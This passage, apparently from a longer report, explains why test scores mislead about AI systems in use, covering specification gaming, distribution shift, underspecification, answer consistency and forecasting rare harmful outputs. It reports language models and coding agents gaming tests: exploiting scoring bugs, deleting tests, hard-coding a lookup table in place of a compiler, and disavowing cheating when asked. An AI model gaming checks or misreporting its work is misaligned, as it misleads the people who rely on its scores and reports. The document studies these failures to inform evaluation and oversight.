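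The score matches what the owner wants for most outputs, but not all. A search through many outputs then favours those with high scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong, so the search selects overrated outputs along with good ones.

The simplest case has an exact solution. Let each output have a worth W and a score S = W + N, where N is error. W and N are independent, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because worth and error have the same distribution, on average half of any given score is worth and half is error, so E(W|S) = S/2.

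The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.24. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18 among 10 outputs and 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58 among 1,000. On average, half of the best score is error, so it exceeds the output's worth by about 1.1 for the best of 10 and about 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

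Searching harder still helps here, because the expected worth of the chosen output also rises, from 1.1 to 2.3. The owner gets a better output but overestimates its worth by more, which might be a tolerable tradeoff.

The bargain fails if some outputs exploit a loophole. Suppose one output in a thousand triggers a bug in the scoring program and scores higher than any output that doesn't trigger it, but is worth no more than the average output, which is worth 0. A small search will probably miss that output, but a large one will find and choose it.

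| Outputs searched | Expected worth without a loophole | Chance that the search finds the loophole | Expected worth with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With the loophole, more searching at first increases the winner's worth and then erases the whole gain, while the winning score keeps rising. Much the same can happen without a bug if the score's errors are occasionally enormous and differences in worth never are, because the highest scores will then be mostly error. Worth can also fall if the actions that raise the score do damage, as when a coding agent deletes the tests it can't pass.

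Output breadth matters in this calculation because a system that can produce more kinds of output has more ways to reach a loophole. The pressure to score well matters because it determines how much of that range the search covers. Input breadth isn't part of the calculation, but it could have an indirect effect because a score that has to cover more kinds of request will probably be wrong about more of them.

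The best-known example is a program OpenAI described in 2016, which it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI rewarded the program for points, assuming that a high score meant racing well. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. This deployment had very little input breadth, with one game and a few controls, but the controls could be combined into a vast number of routes.

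### Gaming by language models

By 2025 language models were doing similar things with software. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers getting impossibly high scores on test tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up. The models could state that users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it, so better wording wouldn't necessarily have helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a comparison of prompts in which the rate of gaming was 80% with the original wording and 95% with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The rise may not be real, but the request plainly didn't reduce gaming.

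MIRI also describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in April 2026. OpenAI had trained a model against a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of a person. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures, so the trained model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used its outputs to train further models, and several ended up mentioning such creatures excessively. People could spot this error because goblins are conspicuous. A reward model that slightly favoured overconfident answers could make a chatbot overconfident in the same way, and people might take much longer to notice.

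*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how gaming changes with the size of the output. The researchers gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could see and run. These visible tests checked one feature at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the specification. The researchers measured gaming as the difference between the two pass rates.

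Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every task size, but they did much worse on the hidden tests for big programs. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates, which is larger than the gap in nine out of ten runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

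One agent, asked to write a C compiler, instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared visible scores, so it kept the lookup table. This run is an example of the bottom row in the table of searches above.

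Deliberate exploits like that were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately, so each passed its own test but the features didn't work together. On one database task, this led to a score of 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard such a result as deliberate cheating. Some of the gap between the two scores is probably due to the difficulty of writing large programs, particularly as weaker models had larger gaps. The result still counts as specification gaming in the sense used here, and it is just as bad for a developer who has only the visible score.

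These results are the most direct evidence that output breadth makes a score less trustworthy, but they have two weaknesses. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Larger programs also had fewer visible tests for their size. The smaller tasks had about one test per 100 lines of code and the largest about one per 840, so the trend could reflect thinner testing as much as longer output. When the researchers made more tests visible, including combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Thinner testing therefore explains at most part of the trend.

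### Work that passes the test and still isn't wanted

A score can mislead even if nobody is trying to maximise it, because it omits things. METR examined this in its August 2025 *Research Update* by giving 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to a coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR graded the results with tests from the projects' own developers. The agent couldn't see these tests, so it had little chance to game them. It passed them 38% of the time.

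METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial extra work. Even for the four that had passed the automatic tests, the agent had not written adequate tests of its own, and three of those also lacked proper documentation. The staff estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, for tasks that had taken a human developer about 1.3 hours. So the agent had done much of the job, but the automatic score measured only the part that was easy to write down. Four is a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

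In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study of 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed the changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The overall success rate was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

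Maintainers rejected some changes because they broke other code or didn't fix the intended problem, not just because of style. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 68% figure is perhaps the most useful for writing a specification, though, because it means that experienced maintainers turned down nearly a third of changes that their own projects had once accepted. Maintainers apply their own standard inconsistently, so anyone writing it down would have to choose between their conflicting judgments.

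Comparing the two METR studies gives only weak evidence on output breadth, though the results are consistent with the hypothesis. In the earlier study, the human versions of the tasks changed over 500 lines of code on average, and none of the agent's attempts was acceptable. In the later one, the human versions changed about 17 lines, and roughly half of the passing attempts were acceptable. But the studies used different models and reviewers, and METR told the maintainers in the second to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in all four passing submissions in the first.

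Newer models do better, but there is still a gap between following a detailed specification and doing what someone wants. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around that gap. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, along with criteria for deciding whether they would accept a solution. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds criteria for "thoroughness", which cover requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

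Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Each solution is scored on many weighted criteria and gets zero if it fails an essential one, so these figures are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept. By contrast, Cognition says that models have become very good at following long and careful specifications, such as a task from another benchmark that specifies even how the program should treat unusual inputs. If that is right, much of the remaining difficulty comes from requirements that users don't state.

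Writing down what a system should do takes a lot of time. The developers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, and in 80% of the tasks the final reference solution differed from the one the project had originally adopted, partly because reviews kept revealing subtle edge cases. An organisation with one repetitive task could spend 40 hours describing good work and then reuse the description for years, but a company whose coding agent gets a different request every hour could not. This is a better argument for the importance of input breadth than the scores are, because the scores don't isolate its effect. Both leading models scored about ten points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, but Cognition had broadened the range of projects, tightened the criteria and enlarged the tasks at the same time.

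### Narrow tasks that models still game

Specification gaming occurs even in narrow tasks, which suggests that input breadth isn't its main cause. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in gridworlds, small text-based worlds in which an agent moves between squares. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden one that also reflects safety. Without any training on these worlds, leading models earned high visible rewards in several of them while failing the hidden objectives. In smaller models, reinforcement learning didn't correct the problem, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they came across the safe one.

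Models can also game a specification when they have few possible outputs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, two of them multiple-choice. In one of those two, models were given an ordinary exam question and told that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. Choosing that answer counted as gaming, and the rate was among the highest of the eight settings. The models had only a few options and didn't need to search for the loophole, because the prompt described it. The researchers accept that the set-up is artificial, and a model might reasonably read the prompt as an instruction. But the result shows that a small set of outputs protects an owner only if the score ranks them properly.

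Other settings were closer to ordinary office work. A customer-service model could send its rating link to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones. A data-entry model, given an empty file instead of an article, could invent a summary. Forbidding the trick reduced gaming to nearly zero in a setting where models could log invalid sales, but made much less difference in the coding settings. The researchers add that a real owner usually wouldn't know which trick to forbid. A prohibition, like any other instruction, has to be written by somebody who foresaw the case. The researchers also found that training models to reason with reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, so training pressure may predict gaming independently of anything about the deployment.

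The cases suggest that output breadth and the pressure to score matter more for gaming than input breadth does. That conclusion is tentative because researchers can detect gaming only if they have a second, more reliable measure to compare with the score, and such a measure is much easier to build for a gridworld or a compiler than for a chatbot that gives advice. The goblins in open-ended text were noticed only because they were so odd. Narrow tasks may therefore dominate the record partly because gaming is easier to prove in them.

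The number of possible outputs can also be a poor guide to how hard a goal is to state. A social network's ranking system puts posts in order, and in the smallest case it only decides which of two posts comes first. That output is easy to describe, but it is hard to say whether the first post should be the one the user will click on, the one they will be glad to have read, or the one that is better for public debate. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that prompted comments and shares, saying it wanted to encourage meaningful contact between people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company's researchers had warned that the change rewarded outrage.

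A longer rule book wouldn't have settled what the ranker should do, because users, advertisers and the company wanted different things from the same list. This is a good reason to rate the complexity of a system's goal separately from its generality, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do. A measure of variability based only on output format would give a ranker of two posts about the same score as a spam filter, and wouldn't reflect the disagreement about what the ranker is for.

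## Inputs outside the tested range, and unstable answers inside it

Even if an owner states the goal well and the score measures it properly, the score covers only the inputs in the test. A system that read last year's invoices correctly may misread next year's. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It takes several forms, some much easier for an overseer to notice than others.

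### What can change after the test

Sometimes only the inputs change. If the accounts department starts buying from abroad, its invoices will look different, but the rules for reading the correct total off each one will stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. An overseer can often spot it by comparing recent invoices with older ones, without knowing the correct totals.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a hospital alarm catches 60% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and also goes off for 10% of everyone else. About 31% of its alarms are correct in a hospital where 7.1% of patients develop sepsis, but about 12% are correct in a hospital where 2.2% do. The alarm distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well in both hospitals, but nurses in the second get about seven false alarms for every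 real one and may stop responding.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. When a government raises a tax threshold, callers to the tax office's help line ask the same question in the same words, but last year's answer is now wrong. The log of questions looks normal, so somebody has to check the answers to find the error.

If x is the input and y is the right answer, covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x), label shift changes P(y) but not P(x|y), and concept shift changes P(y|x). Real changes often combine these shifts. Even pure label shift usually changes P(y|x), which is why the same alarm is less likely to be right in the second hospital.

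### How 2% error becomes 10%

A system's average error rate depends on its error rate on each kind of input and how common each kind is. Let e_k be the error rate on kind k. If kind k makes up a share p_k of the inputs in testing and q_k of the inputs in use, the average error rate is Σ p_k e_k in testing and Σ q_k e_k in use.

Suppose the invoice reader misreads 1% of domestic invoices and 51% of foreign ones, because foreign suppliers write a comma instead of a decimal point.

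| | Error rate | Share in testing | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoices | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Foreign invoices | 51% | 2% | 18% |
| **Average error** | | **2%** | **10%** |

The average error rate rises by 0.16 × 50 = 8 percentage points because foreign invoices' share of the traffic has grown by 16 percentage points, and their error rate is 50 points higher than that of the other invoices. The reader has not become worse at either kind.

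The number of kinds doesn't appear in this calculation. A help line that got 2% of answers wrong on each of 300 kinds of question would have a 2% error rate whatever its callers asked. Input breadth can still matter indirectly, because a system with 300 kinds of input probably handles a few of them badly, and its evaluators may not know which. But each of those kinds usually makes up a small share of the inputs. If one kind makes up 0.3% of the questions and the system gets half of those questions wrong, doubling that share adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the average error rate.

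An overseer who has measured the error rate for each kind of input can recalculate the average whenever the mix changes. This doesn't work for kinds that the test left out, or after a concept shift, when the error rates change. It also fails if the test was unrealistic. When OpenAI analyses errors in its own forecasts, it treats changes in conversations and unrealistic test environments as separate sources of error.

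### Models with equal scores

A developer may also be unable to tell from test results which of several quite different models they have. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Because the term refers to what the data leave undecided, a procedure can be underspecified even when the owner's instructions are perfectly clear.

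Suppose two AI models read invoices. One has learned to return the figure labelled "total due", and the other returns the largest amount on the page. On ordinary invoices these are the same figure, so both models get a perfect score. But when a customer who has already paid a 400-euro deposit receives an invoice for 1,000 euros, with 600 due, the second model returns 1,000. If no invoice in the training or test data involved a deposit, there was no basis in the data for preferring either model. Training may have produced one rather than the other because of the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values.

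With underspecification, identically trained models can have different flaws. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a flaw that the training data encourages. In one case they describe, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks were informative in that data, so any model trained on it would tend to use them.

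To detect it, the researchers retrained models while varying only details such as the seed, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from hospital records. Earlier stress tests include ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, both from 2019. ImageNet-C adds noise to standard photographs, and ObjectNet uses photographs gathered by a different method.

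Many of these systems did one narrow job, so underspecification doesn't require a broad deployment. It does require inputs in use that differ from the test inputs in a way that makes the candidate models give different answers. Such inputs probably appear sooner in a broad deployment, but they can also appear in a narrow one that moves to a new place.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model that uses data from each patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Its inputs and outputs seem about as narrow as the invoice reader's. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

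In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

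Much of the gap may come from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis, rather than from Michigan's patients being different. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition.

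Changing only the definition of sepsis can considerably change a prediction model's score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits. The model's AUC on these visits was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

A model's accuracy can also vary between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition of sepsis at four US health systems, and the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is better evidence of shift than the 2021 result, because neither the model nor the definition changed between sites. The second version, which each site had tuned on its own past patients, did better at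 every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Even so, the score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's alert threshold could have missed many patients or given its nurses far too many alarms.

Differences between patients seem to explain part of the variation. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because these patients' other symptoms make sepsis harder to recognize. Differences can also occur within one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association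 with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that difference could come from the number of patients in each service, since small samples produce fewer significant results. If the rest is real, the relation between inputs and outcome changes from ward to ward.

The sepsis model's inputs were therefore narrow only in that its form had fixed fields. The patients described in those fields varied a great deal, and a count of data types would not have measured that variation.

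The inputs also changed with time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would raise the share by itself. But cancelling operations wouldn't raise the total number of alerts, which grew by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct, but they were still a problem for oversight because a ward has a limited number of nurses to answer them.

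### Asking the same easy question again

A system can also be unreliable when nothing has changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer elementary questions. The Google team wrote questions that each need one basic skill, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel got it wrong and at least three out of four people got it right. They also wrote variants that changed names, wording or layout but kept the logic, and discarded those that every panel model always answered correctly. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

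The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Answering all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each takes 16 correct answers in a row. The calculated rate of doing so averaged 86% for the same five models and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some decline is inevitable because small error rates compound. A system with an independent 97.8% chance of success on each try would succeed 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same single-try score but reached 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

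When a model failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Among the top 12 models, this was true of 61% to 85% of the families with any failure. Different models often failed on the same question. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three questions had only 11 wrong answers in total. Human reviewers had judged that all four questions had the same logic.

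Intuition about what is difficult can be a poor guide to choosing test cases. Across 19 types of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always solved. Models were weak at counting objects and at reading text in images. Reading text in images is most of an invoice reader's job, so a narrow deployment can depend entirely on a task that models do unreliably.

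The benchmark also provides a recent example of models with similar scores behaving differently. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon had single-try scores of 97.3% and 96.8%, and they were consistent on 86.9% and 85.8% of families. At the low setting, Sol's consistency fell to 68.7%, while Neon's barely changed, at 86.8%. This isn't strictly underspecification, because the two are separate products rather than retrained copies of one model. But a company that lowered the reasoning setting to save money couldn't have predicted the effect from the scores at the highest setting.

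The researchers selected questions that had tripped models up, so the 86% doesn't estimate how models do on everyday questions. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, but nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 attempts. The test leaves out agents, although Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser, Kapoor and others that covers them. In that study, consistency between runs and robustness to small changes had improved more slowly than accuracy on several agent benchmarks.

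### Random and systematic error

The two parts of the shortfall need different kinds of oversight. Suppose an invoice is for 1,000 euros. One reader always returns 1,100, and another returns 900 half the time and 1,100 the other half. Both are always wrong by 100 euros. Running the second reader several times would probably expose the problem, but rerunning the first would not.

A standard formula separates the two. If Y is the system's answer and t is the right one, then

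E[(Y − t)²] = (E[Y] − t)² + Var(Y).

The first term on the right is the squared bias, or systematic error, and the second is the variance, or random error. Both readers have an average squared error of 10,000, which comes entirely from bias for the first reader and entirely from variance for the second.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this approach to study how language models fail. They define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first reader and 1 for the second. They generally took at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. For multiple-choice questions they adapted the formula to probabilities, and for software they scored which of the automatic tests the code passed.

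Incoherence, the random share of a model's error, rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this, but even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Yet a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one model. This suggests that length itself may not be the cause, and that an unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is struggling. In either case, an overseer could treat such an attempt as a warning.

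As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

The incoherence measure is easy to misread because it is a ratio, so it can rise even as a model's errors shrink. If squared bias falls from 10 to 2 and variance falls from 5 to 3, incoherence rises from 33% to 60%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, complains that the researchers switch between their technical definition of "incoherence" and its everyday meaning. That seems fair, since a system pursuing one fixed goal could still go wrong in a different way each time. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, adds that the single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies. It is safer to read the finding as a description of how much answers vary than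 as a description of what a model is trying to do.

An overseer can easily reduce random error, though only partly, by averaging several answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues found that this lowered variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged but left bias unchanged. Averaging would help with an invoice. It is much harder with a coding agent working on live systems, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

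Systematic errors are harder than erratic ones to detect by repetition, but easier to plan around once found. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a weaker system whose failures follow identifiable features of the task can be more usable than a stronger one that fails erratically. A company can send the difficult cases to a person and let the weaker system handle the rest. If the failures are erratic, people have to review everything or accept a risk they can't describe. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the invoice reader, whose owners could send every foreign invoice to a clerk once they knew about the problem with commas.

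### Breadth now and change later

Input breadth at one moment and change over time are therefore separate risks, and the weighted sum shows how they interact. The share of traffic that has moved from one kind of input to another, D, is half of Σ|q_k − p_k|. If the error rate for each kind stays the same, the average error can't change by more than D times the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. For the invoice reader, D is 0.16 and the gap is 50 points, so the limit is 8 points, which equals the actual rise.

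A help line might handle 300 kinds of question, with error rates between 1% and 11% depending on the kind. If 5% of its questions shift from one kind to another between one spring and the next, its average error rate can change by at most half a percentage point. The help line may make more mistakes than the invoice reader did in testing, but its overseers' estimate of the error rate will stay nearly right, so they can staff their checks accordingly. The invoice reader's owners would still believe its error rate was 2% when it was 10%. The help line handles more varied questions, but its stable mix makes it the safer of the two to oversee.

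The help line's advantage depends on its different kinds of question changing independently, but an event like a retailer's product recall can change many of them at once. Concept shift is a danger for both deployments, although a new tax law takes effect on a published date, so the help line's staff can retest their answers beforehand. The hospitals had no such date for the changes COVID-19 caused. Restricting the inputs a system accepts would limit some of this change, but the hospitals would still have had sicker patients in their wards.

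Some systems also change their own inputs. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that a sepsis alert may prompt clinicians to order antibiotics and cultures, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. That could make the model look more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small in their study. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding their scores from clinicians, and detected no decline in performance over nearly six months.

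Stability over six months in one hospital group doesn't guarantee stability elsewhere. At the 24 hospitals, the share of patients setting off alerts had also barely changed in the eight weeks before the virus arrived.

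## How much a test can say about behaviour in use

Nobody can list everything that customers will ask a retailer's chatbot, but an evaluator can draw a random sample of real questions and count how many the chatbot gets wrong. Pollsters similarly estimate a whole country's opinions from a thousand interviews. However varied the questions are, the sample can give a good estimate of how often the chatbot fails overall, though a much poorer one of how it handles any particular kind of question.

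### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system passes all n tests in a sample. If its true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, evaluators rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

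The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a disaster as evidence that one would never happen. For an AI system, 3,000 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the average failure rate at about 0.1%.

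As long as the tests are representative, the bound on the average failure rate holds however many kinds of question that average covers. Variety alone therefore doesn't prevent testers from estimating a system's average failure rate.

Breadth does weaken what the test shows about each kind of input. If the 3,000 tests cover 300 equally common kinds, each kind gets ten, and ten clean tests rule out only failure rates above 26%. (The approximation would give 30%, but Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for samples of more than 30.) With the same 3,000 tests, an invoice reader with three equally common kinds of invoice would get 1,000 tests of each, and 1,000 clean tests rule out failure rates above 0.3%. To show that the chatbot's failure rate is below 0.1% for each of its 300 kinds, evaluators would need about 3,000 clean tests of each, or 900,000 in all.

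The 26% is the highest failure rate that the chatbot's evaluators can't rule out for each kind of question, and most kinds probably fail far less often. If all 300 kinds failed that often, 3,000 tests without a failure would be practically impossible. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds makes the result increasingly pessimistic. The bound on the average still applies, so the 300 failure rates can't add up to more than about 30 percentage points. That total still allows one kind to fail often or many to fail occasionally. The retailer could accept frequent failures on questions about gift wrapping, but not on questions about cleaning products and newborns.

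Real kinds are rarely equally common, which makes a random test more likely to miss some. A kind that makes up one question in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing at all in 3,000 random tests. The Good-Turing estimate gives the share of traffic in such missing kinds but doesn't identify them. An evaluator can write extra tests for a rare and dangerous kind, but only if someone has already thought of it.

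Averages can hide bad failures in narrow tasks too. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The system had two possible outputs, and breaking down the results by group was enough to expose the problem. The paper adds that testing on a randomly held-out part of a dataset, as developers commonly do, doesn't ensure that the test covers every situation that matters.

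### Forecasting failures that never occurred in the test

Even a tiny failure rate can produce many failures. A chatbot that fails in 0.1% of conversations fails 1,000 times in a million. A developer wants to know whether some failures, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical, will happen even once.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that got a safe answer in testing may get a harmful one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but the developer can still measure its chance of failing.

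Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries, so the forecast estimates how the highest elicitation probability grows as more queries arrive. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will elicit a harmful answer one time in ten. A developer could make this forecast from a thousand queries without having seen a harmful answer.

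The general method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. If Q is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

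ln(1/n) = aQ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

The researchers tested this method on queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used small subsets to forecast the risk from the worst query in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

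A factor of ten is coarse, but still useful to a developer who would otherwise have only a clean test. One odd query among the top ten can also tilt the whole line. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a single fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to each query would have taken too much compute. The researchers drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they didn't study distribution shift.

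That last limit matters most for a broad deployment. Each chemical or biological forecast covered a narrow range of inputs: queries about one substance, all written from the same prompt. The researchers also got good results with a more varied set, in which 100,000 system prompts gave a model different jobs and personalities before it answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But a line fitted to ten queries about one topic contains no information about a topic the test left out.

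A newer method makes the elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample answers from that version and then correct for the difference. If the original would give a certain harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it one time in ten, each appearance counts as only a thousandth of a failure. In symbols, the estimate is the average of

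[P_original(answer) / P_unsafe(answer)] × h(answer),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

A test that samples one answer per query can miss most of the requests that a model would answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests within 10,000 attempts at each.

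The researchers also had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and some of these changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, but one paraphrase had a 19% chance. An overseer would reasonably treat the two as the same kind of request, since both need the same response. Ten tests of that kind of request would provide little evidence about its risk if they all used the first wording.

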